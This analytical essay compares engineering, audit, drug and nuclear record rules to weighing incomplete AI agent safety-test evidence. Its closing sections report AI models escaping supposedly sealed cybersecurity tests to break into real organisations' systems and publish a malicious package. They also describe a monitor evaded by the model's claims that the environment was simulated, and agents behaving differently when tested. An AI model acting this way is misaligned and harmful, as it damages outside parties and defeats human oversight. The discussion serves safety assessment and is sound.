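| 1. Pressure test | Tests the pipe and checks the records of its diameter, wall thickness, seam type and steel grade | Test pressure divided by at least 1.25: a test at 500 psi allows 400 psi |
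| 2. Pressure reduction | Takes the highest sustained pressure in the five years before 1 October 2019 and divides it by at least 1.25 | 400 psi at most |
| 3. Engineering critical assessment | Analyses the pipe's material and defects to estimate the pressure at which it would fail | Depends on the analysis |
| 4. Replacement | Installs new pipe | Depends on the new pipe |
| 5. Reduction for small-impact lines | Divides the highest sustained pressure by 1.1 and patrols the line more often | About 454 psi |
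| 6. Alternative technology | Notifies PHMSA in advance and documents another form of engineering analysis | Depends on the analysis |

For the pressure reduction, a starting pressure of 500 is divided by 1.25 to give 400. The line must have held the starting pressure for a total of at least eight hours within a continuous 30-day period, so a momentary peak doesn't count. Because pressure drops along a pipeline, the operator must either use the lowest maximum for the whole segment or work out the pressure at each point.

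Dividing a line's past operating pressure by 1.25 treats that operation as a test. A line that has recently held 500 psi would be limited to 400 psi, so it has withstood 125% of its limit, the same ratio as in the hydrostatic test that the NTSB described. The grandfather clause requires no such margin. Even if the San Bruno line had once run at its full limit of 400 psi, dividing by 1.25 would have capped it at 320 psi, below the downstream pressure of 386 psi when the pipe burst. But the flaw was growing, so the lower cap might only have delayed the failure.

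The divisor is larger than 1.25 in two situations. The first is when the general rule on pressure limits sets a higher factor for the line's class. The second is when development around the pipe since the operator laid it has moved the line to a higher class, and the records of its material and pressure tests don't meet the standard. In this second situation, the divisor is 1.39 for a move from Class 1 to 2, 1.67 from Class 2 to 3, and 2.00 from Class 3 to 4 or directly from Class 1 to 3. For the 500 psi line, these divisors give limits of about 360, 299 and 250 psi.

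The smaller divisor of 1.1 applies only where the "potential impact radius", roughly the distance within which a rupture could do serious harm, is 150 feet or less. The operator must also patrol the line and survey it for leaks at least four times a year, or six times in Class 3 and 4 locations. To use a smaller divisor on any other line, an operator has to notify PHMSA and justify it with a model of how cracks would grow, the history of the pipe and any extra precautions.

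Method 2 can greatly reduce a line's permitted pressure if the line has recently run well below its limit. The limit for the line in PHMSA's letter would fall from 650 psi to at most 240 psi (300 ÷ 1.25). An operator who expects to need the capacity again would have good reason to pay for a new test, although the regulation also allows operators who have used Method 2 to raise the pressure later under a separate procedure. Whichever method they use, operators must keep records of the work for the life of the pipeline.

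### The dispute over old tests

Operators tested some pipelines before the federal government adopted its pipeline safety regulations in August 1970. Section 192.517(a) of those regulations lists what a pressure-test record must contain. The industry and its critics disagree about whether an earlier test, such as one from 1962, should count if its record lacks something on that list. According to Applus' *Pressure Testing and Recordkeeping*, operators similarly asked the California regulator after San Bruno whether a verified test that fell short of the 1970 requirements still supported a pressure limit.

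The wording has changed several times, as PHMSA's notices and the American Gas Association's *Comments in Response to Direct Final Rule* (2025) show.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | PHMSA proposes that operators re-establish limits where test records, including those under 192.517(a), fall short |
| March 2018 | An advisory committee supports a version that refers to the records necessary "at the time of construction" |
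| October 2019 | PHMSA adopts the section without those words and keeps the reference to 192.517(a) |
| July 2020 | After an industry petition, PHMSA limits the first group to lines without adequate pressure-test records, whatever else is missing |
| October 2022 | In a letter to the utility National Grid, PHMSA applies the 192.517(a) list to tests from before 1970 |
| February 2025 | PHMSA withdraws the letter |
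| July 2025 | PHMSA corrects the section so that the list applies only to tests under the federal regulations, with effect from 9 October |
| April 2026 | PHMSA corrects the numbering of a paragraph, with effect from 3 August |

PHMSA's *Withdrawal of Interpretation Letter PI-22-0014* (2025) took back the letter for further consideration. In *Pipeline Safety* (2025), published less than five months later, PHMSA called the letter's reading an error. It relied mainly on a statute that bars applying new initial-testing standards to existing pipelines. PHMSA reasoned that the record rules are part of the testing standard, so they can't apply to older tests either. It also objected that the 2022 reading would have imposed large costs by invalidating every older test whose record didn't satisfy the modern list.

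The American Gas Association, which represents more than 200 energy companies, supports the correction. It argues that the rule for setting limits has its own criteria for older tests and has never referred to 192.517, and that PHMSA described the 2019 requirements as prospective. Operators had planned their work on this understanding. A different reading would make them retest lines whose records met the standards of the time.

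The case against starts from the section's purpose, which is to determine whether an operator has enough evidence today to keep running the line at its present pressure, not to punish poor paperwork from 1962. A record that omits the duration of a test is equally uninformative whatever its date. The pipe that burst at San Bruno also came from the period that the correction covers. PHMSA's choice in 2019 to drop "at the time of construction" gives this argument some support, and the American Gas Association concedes that the agency never fully explained the change. The association nonetheless rejects that the 192.517(a) list could decide who must re-establish a limit without also applying to how operators set limits in the first place.

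PHMSA made the correction without asking for public comment, on the grounds that it only clarified existing law. The Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, petitioned the agency on 31 July 2025 to reconsider and suspend the change. That August, PHMSA published a notice, *Pipeline Safety* (2025), inviting comments until 8 September. The corrected wording was still in the regulations in August 2026.

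The industry probably has the better legal argument, because the statute is clear about new testing standards and existing pipelines. But a test's date doesn't affect how much its record can prove, and some omissions matter much more than others. Suppose a 1962 record shows a test at 500 psi, with the gauge at the bottom of a hill, but omits the elevation. Water pressure falls by about 43 psi per 100 feet of height, so a section of pipe 100 feet up was tested at only about 457 psi, which supports a limit of about 365 psi instead of 400. An engineer can recover the missing elevation from a map, but a map won't show how long the test lasted if the record leaves that out.

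After the correction, a record of an older test must still be traceable, verifiable and complete, but it need not contain every item on the 192.517(a) list. PHMSA said in July 2025 that it intended to issue guidance on which records would be enough. Until it does, operators and inspectors have to judge that for themselves.

The renumbering in PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) made no substantive changes. On the same day, another PHMSA notice, also called *Pipeline Safety* (2026), proposed a small change to Method 1. Operators have to cut out pieces of pipe to attach pressure-test equipment, and some believed they had to test the steel of these pieces even when they had good records of it. PHMSA had never intended to require that, and proposed deleting the sentence that gave operators this impression. The sentence was still in the text of 6 August 2026.

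### What an AI assessor may lack

All of this assumes that the pipe has changed little since its last test. According to *Evaluating Stability of Defects*, manufacturing flaws are generally harmless as long as they don't grow, and a test well above the operating pressure is one reason for confidence that they won't. Steel does deteriorate, as San Bruno showed, but usually over years, and engineers can model how cracks grow. But a developer can replace an AI agent's model or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, and the 240 surviving transcripts would then be records of a different system.

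Engineers also agree on what a pressure test is and know much about its limits. *Effectiveness of Hydrostatic Testing* explains that operators must repeat the test often enough to find cracks that grow as the pressure rises and falls. A pipe can also fail at a lower pressure than it withstood before, although this is very rare, and a wider margin between test and operating pressure makes it rarer. A developer can repeat an AI test too, but there is no agreed set of tasks that would settle whether an agent keeps to its permissions. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

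The divisor of 1.25 makes sense because pressure is a single scale, and higher pressures are always harder for a pipe to withstand. A pipe that has just held 500 psi will almost certainly hold 400. Hostile prompts can't be ranked this way, because an agent that resists an elaborate trick may give in to a simple request. A company can restrict what the agent may do, but it has no equivalent divisor for calculating how much to restrict it. Cutting the agent's access from 500 files to 400 could reduce the damage from a violation, but nobody could say how much less likely the agent would be to exceed its permissions.

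## The view that an unverifiable test counts as no evidence

Under the pipeline rules, a test that an operator can't document doesn't support a pressure limit, even if the pipe passed it. Some assessors would treat AI tests the same way. On this strict view, a run that nobody outside the developer can check adds nothing to the safety case. Financial auditors and medicines regulators work under versions of this rule.

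### Why exclude what nobody can check

The developer runs the tests, stores the results and chooses which to show, and it benefits if the assessor accepts them. Outsiders usually have little evidence of their own to check its account against. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of AI had only the same access as ordinary users. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that external review is only as useful as the information and access the developer provides.

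An assessor could give unverifiable runs partial credit, but it is hard to say how much. In the 600-run example, 240 runs have transcripts, and the claim of at most 1% needs 299 clean runs. Another 200 runs appear only in a summary table. If each of these counts as 30% of a documented run, they add 60 and the claim passes. If each counts as 25%, they add 50 and it fails. The table gives no basis for choosing either figure, so the decision would depend on a number that the assessor made up.

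Partial credit also gives developers a reason not to keep transcripts. An assessor who has every transcript can find violations that the scoring missed, but can't find them in a table of zeros. If both kinds of record get the same credit, keeping only the table is cheaper and safer for the developer.

Engineers in other fields have argued about how strict to be about documentation written after the fact. In a 2018 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Paul Sherwood argued that any realistic process has to accept such documentation because it is so common. Bennett (2018), in *Collected stopgap measures*, replied that adding documents later should be a warning sign, and that safety evidence should withstand cross-examination in court.

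### How financial auditors treat missing evidence

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, roughly meaning errors large enough to matter to the people who use them. *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 (Revised)*, in the version published by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, covers what happens when the auditor can't get enough evidence to decide, which is called a scope limitation. Its examples have quite different causes. A company's accounting records may have been destroyed, the auditor may have been appointed too late to watch the stock count, or management may have stopped the auditor from asking outsiders to confirm a balance.

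The auditor first looks for other evidence. If another procedure supplies enough of it, there is no scope limitation and the missing record doesn't affect the opinion. An AI assessor could also look for other evidence about the 200 runs. Computing bills wouldn't be enough, because they might show that the runs took place but not what the agent did in them.

If the auditor finds no adequate substitute, the opinion depends on how serious the undetected errors could be. The standard defines effects as "pervasive" if they spread beyond specific items in the accounts, could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version, has the same definition.

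| What the auditor has found | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion: fair except for the effects of the errors | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| There is too little evidence to tell | Qualified opinion: fair except for the possible effects of the gap | Disclaimer: the auditor expresses no opinion |

A disclaimer is therefore different from a finding of failure. To give an adverse opinion, the auditor needs sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong. An auditor who disclaims lacks the evidence to say whether they are right or wrong, and must explain why. The standard also bars auditors from writing in a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair "subject to" the problem, because the phrase isn't clear or forceful enough. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally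 can't approve one part of them in the same report.

The procedure is stricter when management imposed the limit. The auditor must ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor must tell the people who oversee the company, usually its board, and look for other evidence. If the auditor can't get enough and the possible effects are material but contained, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where this is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Management's refusal may also change the auditor's view of the risk of fraud.

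An AI assessor could use the same scheme. Suppose a safety case makes ten claims about an agent, and the only gap in the evidence concerns a minor claim about how quickly the agent hands difficult requests to a person. The assessor could qualify the opinion on that point. A disclaimer would be more appropriate if the gap affected the claim that the agent keeps to its permissions, and the rest of the case depended on that claim. In the 600-run example, 360 runs (60%) lack usable records for the released agent, which is a substantial proportion.

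ISA 705 applies only to financial accounts, but auditors have a separate standard, ISAE 3000, for other subjects. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that AI auditors should use ISAE 3000 instead of inventing their own rules, and notes that the European Commission used it as a benchmark for audits of very large online platforms. He also admits that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient evidence about a system whose outputs vary from run to run, or how many outputs an auditor should sample. AI assessors can therefore use auditing standards to decide how to report inadequate evidence, but the standards do not yet define how much evidence is adequate.

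### The GVK Biosciences studies

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) applied a severe form of the strict view in 2015. GVK Biosciences, an Indian company, ran clinical studies for makers of generic medicines. Most were bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as the original medicine. Regulators can rely on the original's safety and effectiveness trials only if someone has shown that the generic does this, as EMA explained in the *Synapse Article 31 referral assessment report*, which concerned another contract laboratory.

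In May 2014 French inspectors examined nine studies at GVK's clinic in Hyderabad and found manipulated electrocardiograms in all nine. EMA's *Videnskabelige konklusioner og begrundelse for anbefalingerne om opretholdelse og suspendering af markedsføringstilladelserne*, the Danish text of its scientific conclusions, dates the manipulation from at least July 2008 to 2013. EMA's committee on human medicines asked GVK whether the problem was confined to certain years, studies, people or activities. GVK couldn't show that it was, so the committee treated every bioequivalence study with clinical work at the site since 2004 as unreliable.

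The companies selling the medicines offered several defences, and EMA rejected them all:

- Earlier inspections, including one by the British regulator, had found nothing critical. EMA replied that inspectors examine only samples of a site's work, so a clean inspection doesn't guarantee the rest.
- Patients had used one of the medicines, alendronate, for almost seven years without any sign of a problem. EMA thought that routine safety monitoring would very probably have missed a failure of bioequivalence.
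- A different laboratory had analysed the blood samples from the alendronate study. EMA held that this couldn't make up for unreliable data from the clinic that took them.

According to EMA's *GVK Biosciences*, the agency recommended suspending around 700 forms and strengths of medicines, so one medicine could be counted several times. Around 300 others stayed on sale because their makers had supplied enough data from other sources. For some products containing bosentan, the data came from an acceptable bioequivalence study done elsewhere. The European Commission issued a binding decision on 16 July 2015.

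EMA also rejected some of the replacement evidence. Some companies sent only a summary of a study without the full report, and some couldn't show that the product tested was identical to the one on sale. The 200 runs in the summary table and the 100 on an older checkpoint have similar problems. The rejected replacement evidence is a better comparison for the 600-run example than the GVK studies are, because EMA had found manipulation at GVK but excluded bare summaries without such a finding, and nothing in the 600-run example suggests that anyone changed a result.

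### What drug regulators look for in a record

Medicines regulators judge records by the ALCOA criteria, which require data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a post by inspectors at the UK medicines regulator, recommends the acronym as a summary. The table applies the criteria to the 200 runs.

| Criterion | Question about an AI test run | The 200 runs in the summary table |
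|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Who or what produced the record? | The table doesn't name the person who entered the zero |
| Legible | Can people read it, now and later? | Yes |
| Contemporaneous | Did someone make it at the time of the run? | Unknown |
| Original | Is it the first record, or a faithful copy? | No, only a count taken from something else |
| Accurate | Does it match what happened? | Nobody can check |

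A longer version, ALCOA+, adds that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) uses the shorter acronym but sets the same expectations. A developer that keeps only the batches without violations does not meet the completeness requirement, even if the surviving transcripts are good.

ALCOA does not cover whether a record is relevant, and relevance is the problem with the 100 runs on the older checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues warn that a new tool or a looser filter can change the risk even when the checkpoint is the same, so an auditor should establish that the tested configuration matches the one in use. A strict assessor has to check a record's relevance as well as whether it meets ALCOA.

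### Only 240 runs count

Under the strict view, the 600-run record shrinks to the 240 runs with transcripts. The assessor excludes the 200 in the summary table, the 100 on the older checkpoint and the 60 in the staff message. With 240 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/240) ≈ 1.24%

The remaining evidence isn't enough to support the developer's claim that the violation rate is at most 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the agent would still complete 240 runs without a violation about 9% of the time, and the developer's chosen confidence level allows only 5%. Meeting that level would take 299 runs without a violation, 59 more than the record contains.

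The claim isn't refuted either. No run has shown a violation, and an assessor would need at least six in the 240 runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is above 1%. In an auditor's terms, this calls for a disclaimer rather than an adverse opinion. A regulator might still refuse to approve the agent, but would be wrong to announce that it had failed its tests.

The result depends heavily on the 100 runs with the older checkpoint. If the developer could show that the update didn't change how the agent handles permissions, the assessor might count them. The total would then be 340 clean runs, the bound would fall to about 0.88%, and the claim would pass. The strict view still requires assessors to judge whether evidence from the older version is relevant, so two assessors who both refuse all unverifiable tests could still disagree about this agent.

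### Sound evidence and safe systems

The main objection to excluding unverifiable tests is that some of them are sound. If someone ran the 200 tests properly, the summary table contains true information about the agent, and the assessor discards it. The agent may well be safe enough, but 240 usable runs are too few to support the claim, whatever their results. Even an agent that never exceeded its permissions would fall short, because a perfect score leaves the bound at 1.24%.

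This drawback was large in the GVK case. The company, GVK BIO, called it "highly disproportional" that EMA had extended findings from nine studies to all of its clinical work in Hyderabad. It quoted the French agency as saying that the ECGs weren't essential for showing bioequivalence, since they only tracked the participants' health. The agency had also said that the findings shouldn't be extended to GVK's laboratory and statistical work. GVK BIO had submitted independent assessments by cardiologists, who thought it difficult to conclude that the disputed recordings came from the same volunteer.

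EMA itself noted that there was no evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness, and MHRA's *GVK Biosciences* described the suspension as precautionary. Many of the suspended medicines were probably equivalent to the originals, and EMA probably discarded much sound evidence about them. EMA argued that the manipulated ECGs put the other clinical records of those studies in doubt too. That inference is reasonable for a clinic where staff manipulated records for five years, but it is weaker for studies from 2004, where the case for exclusion was mainly that GVK couldn't show the problem had started later.

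Supporters of the strict view can reply that exclusion is rarely final. The EMA was willing to lift a suspension once a company produced a new study showing bioequivalence, and an AI developer can also submit better evidence. Until then, they would say, the party that could have kept the records should bear the consequences of not having them, rather than patients or the people whose files the agent can reach. This argument is persuasive when a developer never saved its transcripts, but less persuasive when it lost them because a storage company closed.

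They can also separate what the evidence shows from what to do about it. When the makers of alendronate argued that patients needed their product, EMA replied that this couldn't take the place of showing bioequivalence. But it let national authorities keep a suspended medicine on sale for up to 24 months if they considered it critical, provided its maker submitted a new study within 12 months. The evidence for those medicines was no better, but the authorities were allowed to accept the uncertainty because the alternative was worse for patients. A regulator could make the same exception for an AI system that people badly need, as long as it still treated the missing tests as missing.

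### Unfavourable results with poor records

A rule that excludes every unverifiable result would also exclude unverifiable reports of violations. Suppose a developer has 300 clean runs with full transcripts, and a staff member mentions in a message that the agent changed a file without permission in one further, unrecorded run. If the assessor ignores the message, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.99% and the claim just passes, but counting the violation raises the bound to about 1.57% and the claim fails.

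If the strict view were applied evenly to passed and failed tests, it would reward a developer for keeping good records of its successes and poor records of its failures, which is the sort of behaviour the rule is supposed to discourage.

ISA 705 guards against part of this problem. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any other matter that would have required a modified opinion, so missing evidence can't be used to hide known errors. The standard doesn't cover errors that are only rumoured. EMA gave bad findings about GVK more weight than good ones, counting one inspection that found manipulation against ten years of studies, while several clean inspections did nothing to restore them.

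The most defensible version of the strict view is probably one-sided in the same way. An unverifiable result can't support a safety claim, but an unverifiable report of a failure still needs an explanation. Developers have little reason to invent violations by their own agents, but such a report could be mistaken, for instance because a faulty scorer flagged a permitted action, or malicious if it came from a rival. Someone should investigate the report before the assessor either counts it as a proven violation or accepts the 1% claim.

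## The view that the missing test should be repeated or reconstructed

The strict view leaves the developer of the 600-run agent 59 clean runs short of its claim. If the tasks are short, the developer could run 59 more in an afternoon, which may be quicker than arguing about what the 360 unusable runs are worth. On the view that missing tests should be repeated or reconstructed, the response to a gap in the record should mostly be to run the test again or work out its result from whatever traces it left. Nuclear engineers have a formal procedure for parts with no proper history. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, searched more than 141,000 of its old test runs for failures it had missed.

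### What each method can prove

Repeating a test gives a new result about the system as it is now, but it can't show what happened the first time. If the developer reruns the 200 tests in the summary table and sees no violations, the assessor has 200 good new runs but still doesn't know whether the originally reported count of zero violations was correct.

Reconstruction recovers the old result from other evidence. For example, the file server in the test environment may have logged every file that the agent opened or changed. An assessor could compare that log with the agent's permissions and count the violations without any transcripts. This would show what the agent did in those runs, but not what it would do after an update.

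For a decision about release, repeating the test is usually more useful than reconstructing it, because the claim is about the system being released. Reconstruction is the only way to find out whether somebody hid a failure or whether a test harmed anyone outside the company, but it requires enough surviving evidence to work from. The 60 runs in the staff message may have left only a line on a computing bill, in which case the developer can only run new ones.

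Repeating a test can still cast doubt on the old record. Suppose the table reports no violations in the original 200 runs, and 200 new runs produce six. If the agent's violation rate had been the same both times, all six would fall in the second batch only about 1.5% of the time. More likely, the table is wrong, or the agent or the test has changed since.

Safety engineers disagree about the value of evidence produced after development. In a 2018 mailing-list exchange, Andrew Banks wrote that retrospective documentation only lets people tick boxes. Peter Bernard Ladkin replied that whoever documents a system afterwards has to rebuild the argument for its safety, and that if the argument fails, the customer rejects the system. He thought that checking requirements after development was exactly as effective as checking them before, though any fault would cost far more to fix. He is right about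 requirements, which stay the same until somebody checks them. An AI test is harder to redo because the model, the software around it and the test items may all have changed since the original test.

### Nuclear parts without nuclear paperwork

American nuclear plants normally buy safety-related parts from manufacturers with a nuclear quality-assurance programme. When a plant wants an ordinary commercial part instead, such as a relay also sold to factories, it can use a procedure called commercial-grade dedication. The relay has no nuclear test history to recover. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, the buyer or a third party first identifies the relay's "critical characteristics", the properties it needs to do its safety job. These might include its switching voltage and its ability to keep working during an earthquake. The buyer then verifies each one. If they all pass, the plant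 may treat the relay as equivalent to one made under a nuclear programme.

The industry uses four methods of verification, and each has a rough equivalent for the agent in the 600-run example.

| Method | For the relay | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and inspections | The buyer tests it after delivery | The assessor gives the agent tasks that tempt it past its permissions |
| Survey of the supplier | The buyer checks that the factory controls the characteristics that matter | The assessor checks how the developer tracks versions, logs runs and scores them |
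| Inspection at source | The buyer watches the maker build or test it | The assessor watches the developer run the tests |
| Performance record | The buyer collects evidence of how the same relay has performed elsewhere | The developer shows how the same agent has behaved for earlier customers |

A buyer can combine these methods, but the commission limits when a buyer can rely on the performance record alone. Its 1989 letter to plant operators allowed this only if the record came from industry-wide data that applied directly to the critical characteristics and the intended use. An audit also had to confirm that the maker controlled changes to the design, materials and manufacturing process. Many AI developers would fail the second condition, since a model's good record from March is little evidence about the model that replaced it in April.

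Dedication suits a gap in the record because it starts from the properties the part must have today. It is harder to apply to AI because the critical characteristics are harder to list. Engineers know what makes a relay fail, but a developer may not learn which situations lead an agent to exceed its permissions until the agent encounters one.

### The files at Le Creusot

In late 2014 an anomaly was found in the steel of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville, France, and the French nuclear regulator, ASN, asked the manufacturer, Areva NP, to review the work of its forge at Le Creusot. In April 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, of which about fifty seemed to be in service in French plants. According to ASN, the production files contained inconsistencies, modifications or omissions in manufacturing parameters or test results.

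Inspections had not exposed the irregular practices, which ASN later said had continued for several decades. ASN's *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* (2017) lists 49 visits by the regulator's own inspectors since 2005. So ASN had the companies go through the files.

The first investigations found 89 irregularities affecting operating reactors of the French utility EDF, according to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017). ASN then made EDF extend the review to every file for a component from the Le Creusot forge and submit the results for each reactor at least two months before restarting it after its next refuelling. Testimony to the Assemblée nationale described a review of every page, going back more than fifty years.

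World Nuclear News' *Review of Le Creusot records passes milestone* reports that the initial survey identified 6,000 records, of which 3,854 were for forgings installed in nuclear facilities. When the article appeared in 2018, Framatome (formerly Areva NP) had analysed the 1,925 that concerned French power plants, and ASN had agreed that 31 reactors could restart. Deviations were common. EDF's first 12 files covered 309 components and produced 471 anomaly reports and 130 non-conformance reports, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But ASN concluded in its report for 2018 that none of the deviations required repair or immediate replacement, although it asked for some further inspections.

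Reviewing the records did not settle every case. By mid-June 2016 EDF had assessed 79 of the 80 irregularities then known on its operating reactors and judged them harmless, according to ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva's Creusot Forge plant* (2016). The remaining one concerned a steam generator. In July ASN suspended the test certificate for a steam generator at the Fessenheim 2 reactor, because the forging of one large steel shell had departed from the technical file and nobody had told ASN. The departure concerned how much of the steel ingot the forge had cut away before shaping it, which matters because impurities collect at the ends.

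Framatome couldn't cut up a shell that was part of a reactor. It made two new ones instead, with the same grade of steel, ingot weight and dimensions, and tested those, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Fessenheim 2 steam generator*. An independent organisation monitored the mechanical tests, and Framatome also ran checks on the steam generator itself, according to ASN. In March 2018 the regulator accepted that the steel had the properties that the designers had assumed. By then the reactor had been shut for 21 months, as NucNet's *France's Regulator Says Fessenheim-2 Steam Generator Is Fit For Service* (2018) shows. (ASN also required extra inspections at twelve reactors in that period, but for excess carbon in parts from another manufacturer.)

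The review is good evidence that a regulator can repair a very large gap in the records without shutting down a whole industry, but weaker evidence that the old tests were sound. Framatome and EDF did most of the reviewing, and both wanted the reactors running. If someone at the forge had replaced a bad test result with a good one and left no trace, rereading the page wouldn't reveal it. The journalist Geert De Clercq reported that Apave, an outside auditor, said it could reach no overall conclusion about the forge's activities before 2010.

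An AI developer that has saved the model's checkpoint is in a better position than Framatome, because it can make an identical copy for almost nothing, whereas another forged shell would only be similar to the original. A developer that has deleted the checkpoint is in a worse position than Framatome, because nobody can inspect the original model, and retraining with the same recipe may produce one that behaves differently.

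### Anthropic's search of its old runs

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar events in its own cybersecurity tests. In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. The search found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

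The search took two days and was possible because Anthropic generally stores the traces of its benchmark tests, though it had not been reading most of them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), apart from some high-risk tests, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. There were six such runs in 141,006, and a reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

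In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. It fell within the scope of the July review, because Claude had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it took place in the same partner's environment. But Anthropic had not searched the transcript, because the AI agent it used to find runs with possible internet access had missed a set of them. Staff found the missed runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The July figure of 141,006 runs was therefore incomplete.

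Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works. But the first stage could have missed a violation that left no internet address in the transcript, and text in a transcript can persuade an AI reviewer to dismiss a real violation. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly claimed in its written reasoning that the environment was simulated.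 With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

The transcripts were better evidence of what the models did than of why they did it. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was attacking a simulation. In September, after much more analysis of the same runs, Anthropic withdrew that claim and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. This limitation matters less for the 600-run agent, because the claim is only about what the agent does.

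Outsiders still had to rely on Anthropic for most of this information. On 2 September the American congressman Greg Casar complained that the company had not said what period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments. Such logs would give an assessor a separate record of what left the environments to compare with the transcripts. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR access to staff, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

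The incidents also show that a list of critical characteristics can be incomplete. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. It has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests.

Customers of testing companies usually can't run a search like Anthropic's, because the testing company holds the records. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that contracts should guarantee such a search. The tester would keep a dated record of each run, with the version of the test harness, the network settings actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and a reference to the stored evidence. If the tester later found a serious defect in an environment used for the customer's runs, it would have to tell the customer,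 even if it found the defect during someone else's test. The customer could also demand that the tester check which past runs the defect had affected.

These terms would be easy to agree on before a test but often impossible to meet afterwards if the logs had expired. A right to have past runs checked would also be limited by how complete the tester's list of those runs was, and Anthropic's first list was incomplete even though the company held the transcripts itself.

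### Fifty-nine more runs

The simplest repair in the 600-run example is for the developer to run 59 more tests on the released agent, save every transcript and show no violation. Together with the 240 runs that already have transcripts, they just support the claim of at most 1%:

1 − 0.05^(1/299) ≈ 0.997%

The 59 new runs would be weak evidence on their own, and are enough only when combined with the 240 already on file. An agent that broke its rules in 1% of runs would complete 59 runs without a violation about 55% of the time.

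An agent that is safe enough can also fail. With a true violation rate of 0.2%, well within the claim, it has about an 11% chance of at least one violation in the 59 new runs. After one violation, the developer would need 473 runs in total, with no second violation, to bring the upper bound back to 1%. But allowing this second attempt gives an agent with a true rate of 1% about a 7.6% chance of passing at one stage or the other, above the 5% that the chosen confidence level permits. The assessor should therefore decide before the new runs start how many there will be and what happens after a violation.

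Repeating the batch in private until it shows no violations is much worse. If an agent breaks its rules in 2% of runs, the developer has about a 66% chance of getting at least one batch with no violations in three attempts. An assessor can prevent this by watching the runs or by receiving the logs directly as the runs finish.

If the developer reuses tasks from the 240 surviving transcripts and the agent does the same thing each time, the 59 runs add no new evidence. New tasks of the same kind and difficulty would be better. The developer could also rerun all 200 tests from the summary table, which would bring the total to 440 and lower the bound to about 0.68%.

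Whether to repeat a missing test could depend on cost. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours. Fifty-nine runs of that length would take about 600 to 2,000 hours in total, although a developer can do many at once. For most agents, repeating the runs is still likely to be cheaper than delaying a release.

### Why a repeated AI test can give a different answer

A repeat may be impossible because the checkpoint is no longer available. Anthropic could still question the January checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 in September only because it had kept a copy. A company that builds its agent on another developer's model may not be able to return to an old version, since the provider can withdraw it.

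Even with the right checkpoint, small changes in the test harness can alter the result. Anthropic replayed one of the incidents from the point where Claude Opus 4.7 discovered a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. With the transcript unchanged, the model interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of replays, including those in which it only read pages or data. This fell to about 23% when Anthropic added a banner saying that access was not permitted, and to zero with a note from the operator forbidding access.

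An instruction's position can matter as much as its wording. When Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. A developer who rebuilt a lost test with one extra reminder in the prompt could accidentally turn a failure into a pass.

The same checkpoint in the same harness can also behave differently from one run to the next, because a language model's output is usually partly random. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. Anthropic cited this at the time as one reason for cautious optimism. It later replayed the transcript from the turn at which the model had stopped, and the model backed off in only about 5.5% of replays. The replays were imperfect because another Claude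 model had to simulate the outside systems' responses, but they suggest that the original good behaviour was largely luck. An assessor who relied on that transcript alone would have badly misjudged the model, even if the transcript was complete.

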